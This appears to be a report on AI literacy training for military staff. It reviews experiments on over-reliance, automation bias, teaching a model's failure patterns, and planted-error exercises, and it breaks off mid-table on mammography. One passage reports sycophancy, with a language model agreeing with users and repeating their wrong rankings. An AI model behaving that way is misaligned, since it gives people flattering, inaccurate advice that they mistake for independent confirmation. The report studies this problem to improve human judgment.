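*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) argues that AI operators should be trained and evaluated throughout the year, as aircrew are. It recommends lessons on the software and on human habits, including the tendency to take more risks with technology that seems safe. The argument is strongest for jobs in which one mistake can kill people, but the article offers no trial of such training with AI.

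Opinions differ on when in a career this training should start. Christianson and colleagues want AI introduced early in training so that future operators become confident with it through repetition. Augier and Porchia warn of "never-skilling", in which people hand a task to AI before they have learned to do it themselves. A lieutenant who has only seen AI-written plans may not recognize a bad one. A sergeant major who took AI 201 also concluded that people must know how to do a task before AI can help them with it.

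Repeated exposure may well make people more confident, but that is not the goal of the training. Until there is better evidence, it seems safer to teach trainees to do a task by hand first, so that they do not depend on AI from the first day, and then introduce AI while they are still in school. The lieutenant could write several plans unaided, then write new ones, compare them with the software's versions and explain which are better.

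Individual skill may not be enough in a headquarters, where people work under a commander. Yee-Kuang Heng, who studies AI in decisions to go to war, argues that governments need people and procedures that challenge assumptions and groupthink, as well as AI education. An analyst who notices that an AI summary names the wrong river must still say so, and the commander must be willing to listen. Michigan taught its leaders and practitioners on different days. An exercise for both groups together could require a junior analyst to find the error and contradict the AI in front of the commander, and the trainer could score what each of them did.

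## Whether AI literacy courses change behaviour

Published accounts of military courses report completions, comments and hours saved, but not whether the courses change which AI outputs people accept or reject. The evidence on that comes from civilian experiments, in which researchers taught school pupils, students and physicians about language models and then recorded what they did. Most of these experiments are small, and some have no untrained group for comparison.

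### Reading about AI

An AI literacy lesson can be as simple as a text. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The shorter one introduced ChatGPT and described its strengths. The longer one added an explanation of how the model predicts text, a list of its limitations and risks, screenshots of its mistakes, and tips for using it wisely. Students spent an average of 0.9 minutes on the short text and 4.3 minutes on the long one.

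Everyone then did eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined chose from four other answers.

| | Short text (17 students) | Long text (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 38 of 68 (55.9%) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) |
| Right advice rejected | 13 of 68 (19.1%) | 28 of 76 (36.8%) |
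| Sound decisions | 85 of 136 (62.5%) | 87 of 152 (57.2%) |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Readiness to accept, c | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The last two rows are approximate because they use group averages rather than each student's own score. They look much like the results of the imaginary course A, which made trainees warier without making them better judges. Students who read about ChatGPT's limitations accepted wrong advice slightly less often but rejected right advice almost twice as often.

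Because the trial had only 36 students, its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the acceptance of wrong advice to a rise of about 13. The apparent fall in students' ability to tell right advice from wrong could also easily be due to chance. Only the increase in rejected right advice is statistically significant, and it could be anywhere from about 2 to about 33 percentage points.

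Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should also have made students accept wrong advice less often. But acceptance of wrong advice did fall, by 7 points, and the trial was too small to rule out a fall as large as the 18-point drop for right advice. General wariness is therefore still a reasonable explanation. The short text may also have contributed to the gap, since students who read only about ChatGPT's strengths may have become more willing to accept its answers. A third group that read nothing about ChatGPT would have shown whether this happened.

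The errors were fairly easy to spot. In one puzzle, ChatGPT's reasoning gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still used its answer. Current models rarely make such obvious mistakes, so a staff officer will usually have fewer signs that an answer is wrong.

Students who rejected wrong advice had not necessarily solved the puzzle. Of the 69 times they rejected it, they found the right answer only 22 times, which is little better than guessing among four options. Students who took longer to decide accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, so telling staff to take their time may not be enough.

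The researchers also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the long text. That was sensible for testing how the text affects people who read it. But if a service makes a course compulsory, many people will click through it without reading it, and the service's results will include them.

Earlier experiments with short texts had been more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a brief warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Neither result readily applies to staff who use a chatbot every day. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's warning was also more specific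 than a general list of limitations, because it told people when to expect errors.

### Practising with a model

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, and discussed common problems in the models' answers. Small groups then each received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked another question if necessary.

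Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems that the workshop had not used, so they had to apply what they had learned to new material. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils did not know that three of the six prompts left out important information. A military equivalent would be asking whether trucks can cross a bridge without giving their weight.

| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
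|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Discrimination between prompts, d′ | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The clearest change was that workshop pupils were about twice as likely as the other pupils to ask the chatbot a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt. They also distinguished more sharply between answers to good prompts, which they tended to judge correct, and answers to poor ones. On average, they were better at telling good prompts from poor ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

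The workshop may also have taught pupils how to improve a prompt. Pupils who had not taken it scored about 4 points lower out of 20 on problems where they had replaced a good prompt than on those where they had kept it. Workshop pupils showed no such drop. A course that only tells people to write their own prompts could therefore make their results worse.

This is the most encouraging of these experiments, but it has several weaknesses. The school assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability or in their teachers. The analysis accounted for repeated answers from the same pupil, but apparently not for pupils sharing a class. In addition, 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent at the end of the school year, their absence would have inflated the workshop group's results.

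Accepting a suggested prompt also differs from accepting advice, and the difference matters to a military trainer because an officer can write an excellent prompt and still believe a false answer. The experiment measured what pupils asked and how they judged the answers, but not how often they accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

A shorter interactive lesson also changed behaviour. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), American adults took a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which they played a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated model answers, and chose the responses that would earn the highest reward. The tutorial included examples of how models persuade people. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

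Each of the 274 participants then talked to a randomly assigned chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without any good cause, or promoted particular hotels. No real money changed hands. People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. For example, if half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be.

But the tutorial made both the charity request and the dishonest request less persuasive. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to build general resistance, which could also make people turn down good suggestions. They see signs of better judgment in the amounts given, because among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the dishonest chatbot. This comparison is weak because it leaves out everyone who refused, and the tutorial had changed who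 refused.

Training can also change the advice. Language models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 adults with little chatbot experience rank items for survival scenarios, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o, and then rank the items again. People who started with a worse ranking got worse advice, because the model often repeated their errors.

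All participants watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave some of them general prompting tips and taught the others to counter sycophancy by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. With the anti-sycophancy group, the model was then much less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the position the participant had given it. But it included just as many of their wrong items overall, and their final rankings were no better than those of the group given general tips.

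A planner could easily run into the same problem. Typing "I think the northern route is best, please check" may produce agreement that looks like independent confirmation. It is worth teaching planners to type "Compare these three routes" instead, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that better prompts alone will lead to better decisions.

### What trained physicians still miss

Physicians resemble a military staff more than anyone else in these experiments, because they have to judge incomplete evidence in limited time. Some of them had also taken much longer courses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The training had to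 include hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation, according to a registry entry, FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

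Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and gave the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases. Those who received flawed recommendations for three of their six patients scored 73.3% and gave the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three patients whose recommendations had no errors, the 11.6-point gap in reasoning scores means that the errors lowered their scores on the other three by about 23 points.

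These physicians remained vulnerable after 20 hours of training, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. The training may have prevented more than half of the harm if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points overall, but it made almost no difference if they would have lost 12. To find out, researchers would need to give both sound and flawed recommendations to physicians with and without the training.

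The same group also tested whether a language model helps physicians who have been trained to use one. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 such physicians used either GPT-4o alongside their usual resources or the usual resources alone. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, and both groups took about the same time per patient. The study, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, has since appeared in *Nature Health*, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works.

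Again, all the physicians had taken the course, so the trial measured the benefit of the model rather than the training. An American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), did not select physicians for AI training and offers at best a tentative comparison with an untrained group. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians in that trial scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one.

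In both countries, the model scored higher alone than physicians did with its help. Using the model closed about an eighth of the gap between the American physicians' unaided score and the model's, compared with about 70% for the Pakistani physicians. Training may explain part of the difference, because people have to know how to use a model to benefit from it. But the Pakistani physicians also started from a much lower unaided score, and people who are struggling have more reason to take advice.

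A larger share of the possible gain isn't proof of better judgment either, because somebody who copied every answer from the model would have gained all of it. In the Pakistani trial, however, physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. A course on reliance should try to teach people to recognise such cases, so that they overrule the model in them and follow it in the others.

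More recently, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested on-screen cues with 72 physicians who had all received AI training. ChatGPT-5.1 gave them six recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, so the cues improved on training alone. But the traffic light gave physicians new evidence about each recommendation, so the result doesn't show that they had become better at judging advice for themselves.

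### What people say about their own skill

Students who read the long Estonian text rejected more correct advice than those who read the short one, but a school that used only an exit survey would have judged the long text a success. On a four-point scale, its readers agreed more strongly that they now knew how to use ChatGPT wisely (3.42 against 2.77) and how it works (3.37 against 2.77). The text made little difference to how much students felt they had learned about ChatGPT's limitations, and Puppart and Aru suggest that many may have known about these already.

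In France, by contrast, the workshop changed what pupils did, but their answers on attitudes, trust and other views of AI barely moved, so the survey alone would not have shown this change. Questionnaire scores also did not robustly predict pupils' behaviour. The correlation between those scores and the pupils' final marks was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Clerc and colleagues caution that nobody had validated the AI questionnaire for this age group.

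The American tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy and made them harder to persuade, but the higher ratings did not explain why they were harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the tutorial as after the video on AI history. As in the West Point study, the two groups had similar trust scores but behaved differently.

Larger studies without training suggest the same. In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) gave 432 American undergraduates 14 programming questions with advice from a chatbot. Students followed 86% of the misleading advice and rejected 2.4% of the correct advice. They were right about whether to accept the advice 62% of the time, compared with 57% if they had accepted all of it. Students who rated their AI literacy highly did no better (correlation 0.03).

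People also misjudge how well they perform when using AI. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on research led by Aalto University in Finland. In the first study, 246 people used AI to answer 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test. They scored three points higher than a reference population but overestimated their scores by four points on average. People with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people replicated the findings.

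Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concluded that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The studies found a correlation, which doesn't show that a course would cause overconfidence, since people who rate their AI skills highly may also rate their answers highly. Most participants asked the AI only once per problem, and many copied in the question and took the answer.

Overconfidence could still do harm after a course, because an analyst who believes they caught every error has no reason to ask a colleague for a second look. Trainers can easily check for this by asking trainees, at the end of an exercise, how many flawed outputs they think they missed, and comparing their answers with the true number.

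Trainees may not notice whether AI has helped them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They had noticed that it changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. A debriefing that asks whether the AI was useful would therefore fail to identify the 26 students whose accuracy worsened.

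People also underestimate how much they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use it for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. A staff survey may therefore understate how much work already depends on a model.

### Length, practice or closeness to the task

The experiments taught different people different things, so comparing them can only suggest what makes a course work.

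| Lesson | Length | Practice | Compared with | What people did differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian text | 4 minutes | None | A shorter text | Rejected more right advice |
| American tutorial | About 15 minutes | Playing the part of a model | A video on AI history | Resisted good and bad requests alike |
| French workshop | 2 hours | Testing and revising prompts | No workshop | Accepted fewer poor prompts and asked more questions |
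| Pakistani physicians' course | At least 20 hours | Prompting and evaluating output | No untrained group | Unknown |

The evidence that longer courses work better is weak. The longest course has no untrained group for comparison, and the French workshop differs from the Estonian text in the practice it offers as well as in length. A 15-minute tutorial was enough to change behaviour, though it apparently produced general resistance rather than better judgment. These studies do not show that a 48-hour elective would improve reliance more than a two-hour session.

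Practice has somewhat more support. Both interactive lessons that were tested against an untrained group changed people's behaviour, whereas the Estonian text did not clearly reduce how often people accepted wrong advice. Chiang and Yin's warning worked without practice, so practice is not always necessary, but a text may need to state when to expect errors.

The best explanation for the pattern seems to be that people improved mainly at what their lesson covered. French pupils had practised improving prompts and questioning answers, and those habits changed. The American tutorial demonstrated persuasion techniques, and its users became harder to persuade. The adults who learned to write prompts that discourage sycophancy got less imitative responses from the model, but they did not make better decisions. No experiment deliberately varied how closely the lesson matched the task, so this is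 only an interpretation of the results.

It is also unclear how much subject knowledge helps. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025), a pilot with 50 programming students, found that those who rated their programming knowledge higher relied on AI more appropriately (a correlation of 0.37). The later study with 432 students found essentially no relationship (−0.04). Both studies used students' own ratings, which may be a poor guide to what they knew. It is too early to assume that experienced planners will spot an AI's mistakes because they know their subject.

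If training mainly improves performance on tasks that closely resemble it, a course on writing prompts should mainly produce better prompts. An intelligence section would probably gain more from practice in deciding which AI summaries to send to the commander, using a mix of sound and flawed summaries of the kind of reports it handles.

A staff college could test this by randomly assigning officers to one of three two-hour lessons. The first would be a lecture on language models, the second would be practice with general examples, and the third would be practice in accepting and rejecting advice from the officers' own line of work. All three groups would then take the same test with new cases. With 71 people per group, as calculated earlier, the college would need 213 officers, or more if the lessons' results differ by less than 15 percentage points.

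## Teaching where a particular model fails

If people improve mainly at what a lesson covers, an intelligence section should study the mistakes of the model it uses, rather than take a general course that warns that language models make mistakes. The section can test its model on its own kind of work, find the cases the model gets wrong, describe them in plain words and teach those descriptions.

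People who haven't been taught where a model fails have to guess. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people predict where else a model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people's expectations did not match the models' abilities.

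Experience corrects these guesses, but slowly. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players could mute AI teammates that answered badly. Teams muted them more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music, and eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have, when wrong answers might already have lost the team points. An intelligence section that learned the same way would discover each weakness through errors in its own briefings.

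### The four stages

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide the method into four stages:

1. Run the model on cases with known answers, and separate the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.
2. Look for features that the wrong cases share, and describe each pattern in plain words.
3. Turn each description into a guideline, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable", and have people practise applying it.
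4. Test whether people now use the model better.

Some patterns are too rare or too vague to be worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues use two measures to choose among them:

**coverage = wrong answers within the pattern ÷ all of the model's wrong answers**

**error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern ÷ right answers within the pattern**

They treated a pattern as worth teaching if the model's ratio of wrong to right answers was at least 0.5, which means it gets at least one case in three wrong. They suggest that a ratio of 0.33, or one case in four, may be enough where mistakes are dangerous, as in medical diagnosis.

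Suppose that an intelligence section uses a language model to translate captured reports. Its linguists check 1,000 old translations and find 900 right and 100 wrong. They then sort the reports by type (the numbers are invented):

| The original report | Translated correctly | Translated wrongly | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviates a unit's designation | 24 | 36 | 36% | 1.5 |
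| Gives a time relative to another event | 60 | 20 | 20% | 0.33 |
| Is longer than two pages | 440 | 60 | 60% | 0.14 |
| Has a handwritten grid reference | 1 | 4 | 4% | 4.0 |

The coverage figures add up to more than 100% because a report can belong to several groups. A warning about long reports would be almost useless, even though they account for most of the errors, because the model gets 12% of them wrong, compared with 10% of all reports, and analysts would have to recheck 500 translations. The model got four of the five handwritten grid references wrong, but five cases are too few to be sure that it nearly always does, and four errors are a small share of the total.

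Abbreviated unit designations are the best example to teach. The model might read "2/14" as the 2nd Regiment of the 14th Division when it means the 2nd Battalion of the 14th Regiment, which would put a much larger force on the map. Analysts could find 36 errors by checking the 60 reports with abbreviated designations against the originals, compared with about six if they checked 60 reports at random.

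Linguists who sort 100 errors in dozens of ways will find some groups that seem error-prone only by chance. They should confirm each pattern on a new batch of reports before teaching it, and repeat the process if the supplier replaces the model.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) recommends descriptions that people can act on, that are short and simple, and that cover only common or serious failures. For example, an analyst can act on "If the original abbreviates a unit's designation, check the unit's number and size before plotting it," but not on "The model performs poorly on complex military terminology."

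### Whether a model's errors form patterns

The method works only if a model's errors cluster. Stringham and colleagues checked this with 4,900 school maths problems, already labelled by the skill each one tests. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. A lesson on that skill would have left almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors uncovered, although sorting the problems differently might have revealed other patterns.

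Both models are now old. If newer ones make fewer, more scattered errors, trainers will have to test many more cases to find a pattern, and may have to accept a lower error ratio.

The researchers also tested whether software could find the patterns they already knew. Simply giving GPT-4o the failed questions and asking what they had in common usually worked best. Its descriptions often scored close to 4 out of 5 for how well they matched the known patterns, but one set averaged only 2.2. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out important details and could mislead people. A section could therefore let a language model draft the descriptions, but a linguist should check them against the reports before anyone teaches them.

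### The 2023 experiment

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to carry out all four stages, according to Stringham and colleagues. An algorithm found groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. In each lesson, the trainee judged an example and learned whether they and the AI had been right, then saw the general rule with more examples from the same group. At the end, trainees repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

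The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs with the help of image-recognition software. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with advice from GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
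| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons raised scores on the photographs by 5.4 percentage points, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. But another group, which practised on examples chosen by a different method and got feedback without any rules, scored 80.4%. With about 50 people per group, the experiment cannot show that the rules added anything to practice and feedback.

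The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was far better than the people, and because its explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, which already showed people when to doubt it. The comparison was also demanding, since even people who got no lessons saw a card describing the AI and its accuracy on different kinds of case.

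### The 2025 reanalysis

Stringham and colleagues suspected that people had learned something from the exam-question lessons that their final answers did not show. They gave the same lessons to 20 people, then asked them whether they would use the AI for each test question, would not use it, or were uncertain, instead of having them answer the question.

After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the model would fail. The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect by convention.

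This is encouraging, but the study was small, had no control group and used the same 20 questions before and after the lessons. The researchers first tried recruiting online, but some pilot participants gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. They then recruited people they knew, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who may have tried harder than an average class would.

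The scoring may also have inflated the gain. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the lessons, and the correct answer to these was apparently "uncertain", which participants had little reason to choose before they knew what the lessons covered. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0% to 63%, which by itself would add about 16 percentage points to the average score. Across all 20 questions, the average score rose by 11 points for participants with graduate training in computer science and by 20 points for the rest. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning when no lesson applied, which is useful but different from learning where the model fails.

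The results also varied widely by subject. Accuracy in predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary maths, but it fell in four subjects:

| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |

None of the lessons mentioned these subjects, and participants seem to have applied lessons that did not fit. One lesson was that the model does well on sociology. Participants probably extended this to moral scenarios, where they became too trusting and predicted only three failures, down from 16 before the lessons. Another lesson was that the model does badly on maths with calculations. They probably extended this to statistics and machine learning, where they became too suspicious of the model.

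An analyst could easily overgeneralize the lesson on unit designations and start doubting abbreviated place names, which the model translates well. Practice should therefore include cases that look like the model's known failures but that it handles well.

### When spotting an error does not help

An analyst who correctly predicts that the model will fail may still have no better answer. In the invented example, the model correctly translates 40% of reports with abbreviated designations. If an analyst who cannot read the original would guess right only 25% of the time, overruling the model makes the result worse. Lessons should therefore also teach analysts what to do when they expect the model to fail, which in this case is to ask a linguist.

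In the exam-question experiment, people working alone got barely half the answers right, so knowing the model's weak subjects could not help them much. Similarly, the Estonian students usually failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

A newer study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found few model errors that people could have corrected. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants answered questions that tested knowledge, long-document reading and the detection of deception, among other things. The model was wrong about 31% of the time, but people working unaided were right in fewer than three in ten of those cases, or 8.9% of all questions. Trained linguists working in their own field would probably do better than the online participants.

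Cabrera and colleagues saw both outcomes. They asked 225 online participants to identify birds, satellite images or fake hotel reviews. Some participants had help from a simulated AI, and some of those also saw a warning whenever a case was of a type the AI usually got wrong. In the bird task, the AI confused two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw the warning corrected its mistakes because they could tell the birds apart by looking.

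With the hotel reviews, the warnings did not clearly help on the cases they covered. The AI was right about only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since each review was either genuine or fake, people could have been right about 80% of these reviews by always choosing the opposite answer. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to overrule the AI. A lesson for analysts should state explicitly when to do so.

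Overall, people with both the AI and the warnings did better than people with no AI on birds and reviews, but the experiment did not show that they did better than people who had the AI without warnings. The warnings did not change ratings of trust, though they seemed to make people rely on the AI more in cases with no warning. This helped in the experiment, because the AI was right in 95% of those cases. It could be risky for the intelligence section, because analysts who know about abbreviated designations may check the other 940 translations less carefully than before, and those translations still contain 64 errors.

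### Learning by debugging

Trainees can also look for an AI's faults themselves. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this at Delft University of Technology with 234 people, who also had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI gave its verdict and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Participants judged ten reviews, trained on eight more, and then judged another ten.

In the training session, participants "debugged" the AI on eight reviews by correcting misleading highlights and marking its verdict as right or wrong. They then learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same reviews without feedback.

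| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to right advice | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 64% | 61% |

Debugging did not improve reliance, and people became less willing to accept correct advice. But debugging may not have caused the decline, because the changes did not differ significantly between the groups that debugged and the control group. People may have grown tired, as the study took 51 minutes on average. The longer version of *To Err Is AI!* also reports no significant change in stated trust.

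He and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression caused some of the harm. Among people who saw the AI's worst cases first, the rate of switching to right advice fell from 43% to 29%. But the order of the cases made no statistically significant difference either, so this is only a reason for caution.

The choice of cases may matter more. The AI was wrong in half of the training cases but only a fifth of the rest, and nobody told participants its true accuracy. The training was also closer to a general warning than to a lesson on failure patterns, because it was meant to show that the AI's verdicts and highlights could be wrong but did not teach which kinds of review the AI got wrong.

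People may also pay more attention to the number of errors they see than to the kind. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 people, who used an AI less after seeing it make more errors. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. An instructor who shows analysts ten misread designations in a row could therefore lead them to stop using the model altogether. It would be safer to start with some correct translations, tell the analysts that the model gets nine reports in ten right, and then mix the misread designations with ones it read correctly.

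## Exercises with planted errors and what aviation and medicine learned from them

An instructor can plant errors in an exercise by mixing misread unit designations with correct ones and asking analysts to accept or reject each. Aviation has long used similar training. Pilots practise handling engine fires and failed instruments in simulators because these rarely happen in the air.

Practising with software that gives bad advice is also worthwhile. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with an automated aid made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when its advice was correct, but did worse when it was wrong, mainly because they followed the advice even when it contradicted the aircraft movement they could feel. The drop was larger when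 the aid recommended a response than when it only reported where the ice was. A planning tool that proposes a course of action also recommends a response, so staffs that use one have particular reason to practise with wrong advice.

### Meeting a failure and only hearing about it

The best evidence that such practice works comes from a research group in Berlin that simulated a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows. The computer logged every click, so the researchers could measure both how much participants checked and whether they followed wrong advice.

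*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an early experiment on training people to use a diagnostic aid. The researchers warned all the trainees that the aid could fail, but let only some of them see it give false diagnoses before the main test. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the ones who had only heard the warning, but they didn't watch the system any more closely when the aid was silent.

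Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses a fault, with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for half of the group. In the test, it missed two more and then gave a false diagnosis. At the first miss, 80% of those who had only heard the warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, probably because the warned group had learned from the first.

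Of the students, 74% accepted the false diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had been opening only about 60% of the readings they needed to check the aid's diagnoses. Practice with an aid that stayed silent had taught them to watch for silence but not to question its diagnoses.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with 88 students. Everyone practised with a reliable aid and was warned to always cross-check it. In the main session, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students. At the end, it gave all of them a false diagnosis.

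| Failure met beforehand | Effect on checking | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses (early Berlin experiment) | More checking of diagnoses, no closer watch when the aid was silent | No clear result |
| Missed faults (Bahner and colleagues) | Closer watch when the aid was silent, no more checking of diagnoses | Far fewer people overlooked the next missed fault; just as many followed a false diagnosis |
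| One false diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% | 2 of 44 followed a false diagnosis, against 9 of 44 |

The last row is the strongest evidence that experiencing a failure reduces over-reliance, but it is based on only eleven errors, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 percentage points. Whether people saw five or twenty correct diagnoses before the final failure made no significant difference.

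A later experiment by other researchers tested people a week after training instead of on the same day. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant with a diagnostic aid that was fully reliable, prone to false diagnoses or prone to misses. Those who trained with the miss-prone aid were very likely to follow a false diagnosis, which fits what Bahner and colleagues found.

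All of these studies tested older automation on engineering students and other novices, and they made checking easy. Participants in the Berlin simulation could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, while an officer may have to open forty reports to verify a one-page AI summary. The officer could learn the same lesson from a planted error and still not have time to act on it.

No published trial seems to have repeated the comparison with a language model, giving one group planted errors in training and another only a warning. The trial of trained physicians included false ChatGPT recommendations in the test but not in the course. The Delft "debugging" experiment put errors into training with a simpler AI, and reliance did not improve.

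The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two people who had already seen the aid fail still followed it into a second error. A commander should expect such training to reduce errors and keep other safeguards for those that remain.

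### Wrong suggestions in medicine

Medicine has the clearest measurements of how planted errors affect professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table combines the results with the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

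| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
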